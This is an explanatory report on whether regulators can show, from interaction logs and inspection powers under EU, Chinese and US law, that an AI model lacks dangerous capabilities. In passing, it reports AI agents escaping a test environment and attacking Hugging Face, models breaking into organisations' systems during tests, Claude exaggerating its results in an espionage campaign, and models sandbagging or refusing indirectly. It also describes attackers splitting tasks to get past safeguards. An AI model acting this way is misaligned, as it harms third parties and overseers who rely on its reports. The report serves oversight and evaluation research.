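# Can regulators verify from logs and inspection access that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities?

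## What would a regulator have to show to say that a model lacks a capability?

A general-purpose AI model is a program, such as a large language model, that can perform a wide range of tasks, from drafting letters to writing code. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its outputs. Developers do not program each ability individually, so, as *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out, they do not know what a system can do before they test it, and sometimes they still do not know afterward.

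Governments worry that AI models may be able to break into computer systems, help design biological weapons or manipulate people. Laws increasingly require AI providers to keep records, answer inspectors and open their models to official testing. With these powers, a regulator can catch a model doing something dangerous, but it is harder to show that a model cannot do it.

Developers' own safety plans already rely on concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure, in which evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer holds it back or fixes the problem. Otherwise, evaluators and developers assume it is probably safe to release, and this assumption is the procedure's main weakness.

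### What an inspector has to work with

An interaction log stores what users or programs sent to a model, what it answered and which tools it used. Some logs also include the model's reasoning, which is the text it generates before its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) looked for signs of capability in transcripts of tests that had become too easy to separate models by score. Reasoning and tool use carried useful signal in some domains, while the models' messages did not. The transcripts came from tests rather than customers' conversations, but the findings give some reason to think that a provider that logs only chat text leaves out a good deal of useful evidence.

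Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists methods such as fine-tuning (a further round of training on a chosen task), better prompts, extra tools, and setups in which several copies of the model work together. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, in which differences in elicitation affected performance on certain tasks far more than differences between model versions did.

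Inspection access covers whatever a regulator may see or operate at a provider, including documents, staff, logs and the model itself. With black-box access to the model, an inspector can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the inspector read and change the weights and the internal activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes an input. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a grey-box level between the two, where an evaluator might see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on data the evaluator chooses.

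### Behaviour, propensity and capability

Behaviour is what a model has done on particular occasions. Propensity is what it tends to do. Capability is what it could do if someone used, prompted, equipped or further trained it in some feasible way, whether or not anyone has yet done so. Logs record behaviour directly, and a large enough set of them gives some evidence of propensity, but regulators have to infer capability.

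Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference between propensity and capability mathematically. In standard test theory, the chance of success on a question is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's capability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so the chance of success peaks inside an "ideal band" and drops on either side.

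Their example is a system that must pick the pot with more money but also prefers red. Offered $100 in a red pot and $101 in a blue one, it fails if it has even a slight preference for red. With $200 in the blue pot, it fails only if that preference is much stronger. An inspector who saw only the wrong picks might conclude that the system could not compare two numbers.

Safety training creates the same confusion between propensity and capability on a larger scale. Developers commonly fine-tune models on human ratings so that they decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that this leaves the ability mostly intact and changes how often the model attempts the task. They note that a little more fine-tuning easily undoes the effect and that suitable prompts bypass it. A log full of refusals is therefore good evidence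 about propensity but poor evidence about capability.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

To show that a model has a capability, a tester needs only one method that works. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task "conclusively establishes" that the model has the capability. That is slightly too strong. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition. Luck and memorised answers cause the same problem, so a careful tester varies the question and checks that the model still succeeds. If it does, later failures don't show that it lacks the capability.

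To say that a model lacks a capability, a regulator would have to show that no feasible method can draw it out, including methods nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. After another team built better scaffolding, the software around a model that feeds it tools and intermediate results, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An inspector who had stopped at the first result would have mistaken a weakness in the test for a weakness in the model. Testers also have no principled way to tell when they have found the best possible method for drawing out a capability.

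*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies how much more a successful test reveals than a clean one. If a test procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. For a rare harm, a clean result on a fixed list of prompts barely changes those odds, multiplying them by a factor close to 1.

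Failed attempts to elicit a capability are still some evidence that the model lacks it. Kaur also considers a skilled testing campaign that would draw out harm from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If that campaign finds no harm, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. These rates are illustrative. In practice, a failed attempt is stronger evidence when the method was more likely to succeed on a model that had the capability, so someone has to establish that likelihood.

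### Writing the absence claim down

An absence claim states that a model cannot reach a given level on a given dangerous task with a given amount of effort. In symbols:

max { S(M, e, T) : cost(e) ≤ B } < t

To say that model M lacks a capability, a regulator would have to show that its success rate S on task T stays below the threshold t under every elicitation method e within budget B.

Translating Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua with almost no presence on the web, is a harmless example of a capability. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a benchmark in which models translate Kalamang using one grammar book and 375 paired sentences. In this example, the symbols have the following meanings.

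- **T** is the task: translate Kalamang sentences that the model has not seen into English, with a fixed rule for what counts as acceptable.
- **S** is the share of sentences that the model translates acceptably.
- **t** is the level that matters, say 60 sentences in 100.
- **e** is a way of getting the translation. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) sets out several prompts: a bare request, a request with example sentences, and a request with the text of a grammar book. Fine-tuning on the 375 pairs would be another method.
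- **B** is the most that anyone may spend on the method, counting money, computing, skilled time and materials.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model produces 4 acceptable sentences in 100 from the bare request, 25 with the examples, 48 with the book, and 66 with the book plus fine-tuning. If these are the best methods at each budget and the threshold is between 48 and 66, the absence claim is true for a budget that covers only prompting and false for one that covers fine-tuning. "The model cannot translate Kalamang" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the threshold t and the budget B.

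The "max" matters too, because a person who wants the translation needs only the method that scores 66. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability by the average score over a range of questions and prompts, which is a sensible choice for research on how models work. But the four invented scores average about 36, so on that measure the ability is missing.

Setting t takes care because a model can be dangerous even if it succeeds only occasionally. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which a model has practically no chance from those it solves reliably, with an unstable region in between. If a model in that region succeeds at a dangerous task once in twenty tries, fifty independent tries give at least one success about 92% of the time. Where the user can easily recognise a success, making fifty tries is another method within the budget.

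To set B, a regulator has to decide whom it is worried about. The developer's framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ties elicitation effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this principle for human misuse, where only abilities that humans can draw out matter, but they expect evaluators to find it easier to outdo amateurs than to outdo states. They do not think the principle applies to a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that its testers never found. It is hard to see what B should be for that risk.

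Even with every symbol fixed, the claim rests on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* lists three for existing models: evaluators have thought of all the relevant routes to harm, failure on the proxy task implies failure on the dangerous one, and elicitation was adequate. The first two concern the choice of T. The third concerns the "max", because testers try only some of the methods that B allows. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, which seems a modest requirement for anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability.

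### The model and the deployed system

M can mean either the model's weights alone or the deployed system that customers use. The deployed system combines the weights with safeguards such as filters and account controls, and often with tools and standing instructions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats both as natural boundaries and leaves the choice to whoever designs the study.

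Suppose the provider of the Kalamang translator adds a filter that never fails to block translations from Kalamang. The claim that the capability is absent is then true of the deployed system but false of the weights, which can translate as well as before. Harding and Sharadin describe such an ability as "masked". Real filters do fail, and a claim about the system holds only while its safeguards work. It can become false overnight if someone finds a prompt that gets past the filter, if the provider loosens the filter, or if a thief copies the weights and runs them without it. Charnock and colleagues note that guardrails can also hide the underlying model's capabilities from testers who can use only the commercial product.

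A deployed system can also have capabilities that the model alone lacks. With an online Kalamang dictionary, for example, a system might manage translations that the model could not, and an inspector who tested only the model would miss this.

Fine-tuning is hard to place on either side of this boundary because it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin say that the result is strictly a new model, but that if very little computing is enough to bring out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. A regulator can mostly avoid the question of whether the model is new by counting the resources needed for fine-tuning toward B wherever a likely misuser could do it, as with published weights or a service that lets customers train their own version.

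### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a model "lacks" a capability may mean any of four things.

1. **"Not seen in the logs."** No stored interaction shows the model doing the task.
2. **"Not produced in our tests."** Testers tried to get the model to do it, by methods they can list, and failed.
3. **"Not obtainable within budget B."** No method costing B or less would bring the model up to the threshold, including methods that the testers did not try.
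4. **"Not present at all."** The ability is not in the weights, however skilled or patient the person looking for it.

The first two claims are about past events, and an inspector can check them against records. The second is usually stronger because testers look for the ability, whereas most customers never ask for it. But the second can be true when the first is false, because a customer may have stumbled on a method that the testers missed. This is a good reason to read the logs even after thorough testing. The third is the actual claim of absence. It is about what would happen if somebody tried harder, so no number of failed attempts can prove it. It is also the claim that a regulator most needs when the concern is misuse by people.

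The fourth claim is meaningful only with a limit, since enough new training could presumably teach a model many things. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent abilities, which can be brought out by prompting or by steering the model's internal state, from absent ones, which the model has to acquire through training. The distinction is blurry because fine-tuning and training differ only in degree.

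A more basic obstacle is that a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran proves, within a simplified model of testing, that an AI system able to draw every distinction its evaluator draws can answer as a weaker system would, and that no test of behaviour can expose an exact imitation. Passing such a test can show that a model tells certain things apart, but an evaluator who concludes from a failure that it cannot has to assume that it is not sandbagging. That assumption may well be reasonable for a particular model, but it needs its own evidence, and the third claim depends on it as much as the fourth does.

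## What do current laws make providers keep, hand over and open?

The European Union's AI Act requires log-keeping for high-risk AI systems and gives regulators the power to test general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems are products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing, or safety parts of goods such as medical devices. Many general-purpose models run inside products that are not high-risk. A regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot's model could help with a cyberattack therefore has a strong right to test the model, but no legal guarantee that anyone has kept a record of its use.

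### The EU's log duties

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Its second paragraph, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for these logs, all of which concern the system's behaviour rather than its capabilities. The logs should help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial change, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

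The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a list of suspects. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to work out which events to log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging practice is inadequate even for tracing failures. Typical logs record inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion between people and machines about who was supposed to do or check what.

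Article 19 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A national authority can obtain the logs from the provider with a reasoned request. Both retention duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls, so if a hospital runs a system on its own servers, the provider may have nothing to hand over.

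The logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet, even to providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the rules on these systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* and *Article 19*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

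Providers of general-purpose models have no comparable duty. Article 53 requires them to write technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Neither article mentions interaction logs or sets a period for keeping them. The European Commission's guidance on what these providers should submit lists notifications, incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports, all of which providers write about their own models. A provider may well need logs to notice an incident, but it decides how much to record and when to delete the logs.

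### Requesting information and testing the model

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and do not depend on the postponed rules. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, exercises the powers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a sequence in which the office first requests information, then evaluates the model and finally demands changes.

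The first power is in the European Commission's *Article 91*, which lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any further information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Interaction logs could plausibly count as further information, for example if the Commission doubted that a provider was reporting all its incidents. But the Commission can only obtain what the provider still has, which excludes conversations it deleted or never stored.

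Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for doing so: to check compliance when the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, and to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Christoph describes the alert as a trigger, but the words "in particular" suggest that the office can act without one. The second ground matters most for checking a claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because it lets the office investigate what the model can do even when the provider's paperwork is in order.

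Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding. The Commission could therefore act on a finding that a model has a dangerous capability, but none of these articles provides for certifying that a model lacks one.

The AI Office alone supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. For these systems, Article 75a lets inspectors enter the provider's premises and interview people, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Articles 91 and 92 contain no such power for models. A company that only sells access to its model therefore faces requests and evaluations, while one that also runs a popular chatbot may face on-site inspection as well.

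Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, failing to answer a request and refusing access to a model. A provider therefore can't lower its maximum fine by refusing evaluators access instead of letting them find an infringement. Mondaq gives the correct figures for refusing to cooperate, but Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million, which comes from Article 99 and applies to misleading information about AI systems.

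### What the Commission can make a provider open

Article 92 contains little detail on access. It names APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August.

Under the first paragraph, the Commission must issue a decision that specifies the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access, along with a deadline. The decision may also set minimum levels of performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). Without a minimum throughput, a provider could allow only ten requests a minute, which could keep inspectors from making the thousands of attempts that good elicitation may need.

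The second paragraph lists what the Commission may request:

- **APIs and internal access.** An API on its own usually gives black-box access. The Regulation does not define internal access, which presumably means the tools and interfaces that the provider keeps for its own use.
- **Source code.** This is the software that trains and runs the model. It does not include the weights, so a right to source code alone would not let evaluators run the model themselves.
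- **Model weights.** With the weights, evaluators can examine the model directly and, if the conditions allow it, run it on other machines.
- **Hosting infrastructure.** These are the servers and software on which the model runs. Filters and logging software often run there too, so this access can help inspectors see what surrounds the model as well as the model itself.
- **The system state.** Evaluators may inspect and change it during an interaction. The Regulation leaves the term undefined, but a natural reading would include the internal activations and whatever the system has stored in memory. That would be white-box access.
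- **Access equal to employees'.** The Commission may request every level of access that the provider gives its own staff, and the list does not stop there. If some employees can use a version of the model without its refusal training, evaluators have a good argument for using it too.

The Commission's access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so it should expect to explain why it needs the weights when API access might be enough. A provider could challenge that explanation in court. But the same paragraph also requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A filter that blocked the evaluators' test questions would seem to be such a constraint.

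The paragraph does not mention fine-tuning, a serious omission for capability tests. Access to the weights and the right to change the system's state both suggest that fine-tuning is allowed. But a provider could argue that training a new version goes beyond inspecting the existing one, so the Commission should name fine-tuning in its decision.

The third paragraph lets the Commission make a provider disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The main reason, according to Uuk (2026) in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, is that a provider that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. Test questions would also lose much of their value if the provider could read them. Disabling the logging leaves a deliberate gap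 in the provider's logs, so the Commission would have only its own records to prove what the model did in those sessions.

The last paragraph of Article 2 requires providers to give access, without undue delay and within the deadline, to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. Article 14 lets the Commission set the method and duration for sharing information through APIs in or near real time. That power would suit a live feed of logs, but it does not require providers to supply one.

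The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months (Article 3), and it can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or from the scientific panel (Article 4). Security objections may still limit how much of this access the Commission uses, particularly access to weights.

The Regulation does not set a threshold for dangerous performance or specify how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation. Even with strong access, the Commission has to decide both before it can conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Under Article 6, the Commission can reopen closed proceedings if its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

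### How the final text differs from the draft

The Commission published a draft in March 2026. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, described its provisions and recommended changes. The draft already contained the main access powers, which covered weights, hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system state and employee-level access, and it let the Commission have logging disabled. The final text splits these powers, which were in one paragraph of the draft, into two.

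The clearest changes concern the experts. Uuk complained that the draft did not require them to declare conflicts of interest, but the final text does. He also wanted the Commission to remove experts who lose their independence, and the final text allows but does not require this. It leaves out his stricter rules on earlier work for the industry and his proposed 12-month ban on joining a provider afterwards.

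Uuk asked for an explicit right to access two versions of a model, one from before the provider applies its safety measures and one with its safeguards in place. The final text mentions neither, so evaluators who want the first version have to argue that the clauses on employees' access and on constraints entitle them to it.

Uuk also asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and for published summaries of the findings, but the final text contains neither. The Commission can still allow plenty of time in each decision. However, outsiders may never learn how long evaluators had or what they tried, and both affect how much confidence a clean result justifies.

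The provisions on interim measures changed little, if at all, in the final text. Article 5 lets the Commission act urgently before it opens proceedings, such as by keeping a model off the market. Uuk wanted this power to continue after proceedings open, but the final text still mentions only the period before. The Commission can also act only if there is an apparent infringement of the Act, so a suspicion about a model's abilities would not be enough by itself.

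### The first requests, and no evaluation yet

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which cannot be right because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 August.

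Virkkunen told TVN24, in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that the Commission had sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about twenty. The safety questions covered the companies' use of outside experts to test their models and their monitoring of models on the market. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work because, Virkkunen said, the models have become harder to assess. The Commission could learn from the answers whether a provider had arranged competent tests, but not how the provider's model would behave in the Commission's own tests.

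Each request was titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, according to Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. The text of Article 91 contains no such exception for providers of general-purpose models, who must supply what the Commission requests.

Incidents at two companies then led to more questions. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack, and that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs. Detailed records helped to trace what had happened, but Anthropic reviewed its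 own runs, and a regulator would have had to know about them before it could request them.

The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the incidents and sent further questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Providers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a reporting duty does not help in those cases.

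It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models still in testing. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that experts therefore doubt it applies to these incidents. A Commission official argued that it can apply when a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, the Commission may have to wait until a model is released before it can use its strongest access powers to check whether the model is dangerous.

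As far as public statements show, the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, a spokesperson says that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, which could end in fines, in December or January. The Commission can start an evaluation before opening such proceedings, because the Implementing Regulation lets it use its other powers first.

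Limited capacity may be one reason for the delay. In June, only 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments to test advanced models itself. The Commission has also invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a provider for an extended period. Its *Call for participants* mentions internal deployment logs among the things these evaluators might see.

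### China

China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation cover services that generate content as well as those that rank or recommend it. Article 28 requires providers to keep network logs as the law prescribes, cooperate with security assessments and inspections, and give the authorities the technical and data support they need. Those authorities include the internet regulator, the police, and the telecommunications and market regulators.

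The Cybersecurity Law requires providers to keep network logs for at least six months. It mentions these logs alongside the monitoring of network operations and security incidents. Such logs are enough to trace who used a service and when, but the law does not make clear whether a provider must keep the full text of every prompt and answer. Without that text, regulators could learn very little from the logs about what a model can do.

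China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI add a duty to explain. Under Article 19, a provider under inspection must describe the source, scale and types of its training data, its rules for labelling data, and how its algorithm works. It must also provide necessary technical and data support. Neither Article 19 nor Article 28 mentions weights or internal activations, which the EU Regulation lists. An inspector could interpret "necessary" support broadly, so Chinese authorities may have wider discretion in practice. Outsiders have more difficulty telling what the authorities could demand or what a completed inspection had covered.

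These duties mainly support tracing and supervision of the service. A security assessment could include a test of dangerous capabilities, but neither article requires such a test or describes how to run one.

### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires developers to publish information. Large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally.

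Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If they redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, they must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which may reveal evidence missing from a published summary. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

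SB 53 does not require developers to keep interaction logs, and it gives officials no right to run a model or examine its weights themselves. Officials can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises, and they can learn whether outside evaluators tested a model and what the developer says they found. The law does not require the developer to provide the evidence officials would need to check whether those evaluators tried hard enough.

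New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes a similar approach. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline should help officials respond to an incident, but these duties do not provide a measure of what a model could do before an incident happens.

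The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives no regulator a legal right to inspect a model.

### Comparing the regimes

In the table, "purpose" means the main use a regulator could make of each set of duties. Only the EU's power to evaluate general-purpose models expressly provides for official testing with access to a model's weights.

| Regime | What providers must log or record | For how long | Who may inspect | How deep the access goes | Maximum penalty | Purpose |
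|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Events relevant to risk, monitoring and operation | At least six months, subject to other law | National authorities; the AI Office for systems built on the provider's own model | Logs and documents; premises and interviews where the AI Office is in charge | €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the main duties | Tracing incidents |
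| EU, general-purpose models | Technical documentation; also serious incidents for models with systemic risk. No duty to keep interaction logs | No period for logs | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | Up to weights, source code, infrastructure, system state and employees' access | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Checking paperwork under Article 91; measuring capability under Article 92 |
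| China, 2022 and 2023 rules | Network logs | At least six months | Internet, telecommunications, police and market authorities, among others | Explanations of data and algorithms, plus "necessary" technical and data support | Depends on other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law | Tracing incidents and supervising services |
| California, SB 53 | Published framework and reports; incident reports; full versions of redacted documents | Five years for the full versions | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Documents and summaries | $1 million per violation | Checking paperwork and learning of incidents |
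| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety protocols; incident reports | No period for interaction logs | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees; the attorney general enforces | Mainly documents and reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Checking paperwork and learning of incidents |

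## What can interaction logs reveal about a capability?

Interaction logs would show only what people happened to get the model to do, even if the provider had kept every interaction, nobody had altered the records, and a regulator had the staff and software to read them all.

A dangerous capability leaves a recognisable trace in the logs only if someone asks for it, the safeguards let the request through, the model answers in full, and a reviewer recognises that the answer would work. The estimated number of traces is the number of conversations multiplied by the rate at each of these four steps. The figures below are invented and describe a model that does have the capability.

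| Step | Rate | Conversations left |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | | 1,000,000,000 |
| A user asks for the dangerous task | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The safeguards let the request through | 2% | 20 |
| The model answers in full | 10% | 2 |
| The reviewer recognises the success | 50% | 1 |

On average, then, a capable model leaves one recognisable trace in a billion conversations. If the 1,000 requests succeed or fail independently, there is a 37% chance that it leaves none. A model without the capability also leaves none, so reading a billion conversations and finding no trace provides little evidence for the effort. It multiplies the odds that the capability is absent by 1/0.37, or about 2.7.

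### Few people ask, and fewer have the tools

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity with its Claude models. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The low figure could mean that Claude was bad at lateral movement or that few users had asked for help with it, and a count of log entries can't show which.

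Some capabilities also appear only when a user builds the right software around the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group wrote a framework that broke each attack into small tasks, handed them to several copies of Claude and combined the results. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

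Guru and colleagues found that the group GTG-1002 had used 30 attack techniques, fewer than several accounts they rated as low-risk. The group stood out because its framework let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another. Before anyone built such a framework, logs of the same model would have shown it helping hackers with separate tasks. Testers can build one themselves without waiting for an attacker to do it. Anthropic says its own evaluations had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months.

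### Better safeguards make the logs less informative

In the illustration, the safeguards let through 2% of dangerous requests. Suppose the provider cuts this to 0.2% and the other rates stay the same. The expected number of traces falls to 0.1, so a search has a 90% chance of finding none, even though the model is as capable as before. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the model lacks the capability by only 1.1. With no safeguards, the same model would leave about 50 traces, and finding none would be overwhelming evidence that it lacked the capability.

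Safeguards and restricted access can make the most capable models look the least dangerous to an inspector who judges them by recorded misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it points to the safeguards that limit what they will do. Yet Guru and colleagues describe an early version of Mythos as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mythos was also closed to the general public, so fewer people could try to misuse it.

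In a biology case from the same report, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with it. Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, blocked such work on its stronger models, so all of these exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to its weakest class. Anthropic judged that most of the help was clerical. That is useful evidence about Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, but not about how much a stronger model could have helped.

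Some developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual safeguards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic used one to measure how much an early Mythos model helped people write virology protocols. Logs from such a version would reveal far more per conversation, but would cover only the few people allowed to use it. For the risk of a model misbehaving on its own, Delaney and colleagues count benchmark results as evidence of the model's means and logs of observed misbehaviour as evidence of its motive, and therefore of its propensity to misbehave.

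### The model may answer only in part

Users often have good reason not to ask for everything at once. GTG-1002 presented each task to Claude as routine security work, and each looked legitimate on its own. A group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets split its work across sessions so that none of them revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. In cases like these, no single conversation contains the full answer, so a reviewer has to link many sessions to recognise it.

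A model may also fail a task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed published test logs and reports from several testing organisations. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. Ordinary users have less time and skill than the professionals who set up these tests, so they probably leave more of a model's ability unused.

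Refusals can look like inability too. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, investigated why models had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking exercises. In some transcripts the model declined a key step as too dangerous, and in others it stopped making progress halfway through. The researchers created a separate category for indirect refusals, in which the model avoids the task without saying so. A reviewer could easily mistake these for inability.

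### A transcript seldom shows whether the advice worked

Success is easiest to recognise in hacking, because a log of an AI agent can include the target system's responses, such as whether a login worked. But according to Anthropic, Claude often exaggerated its results during the espionage campaign, claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. A reviewer who trusted the model's own summaries would have overestimated what it had done.

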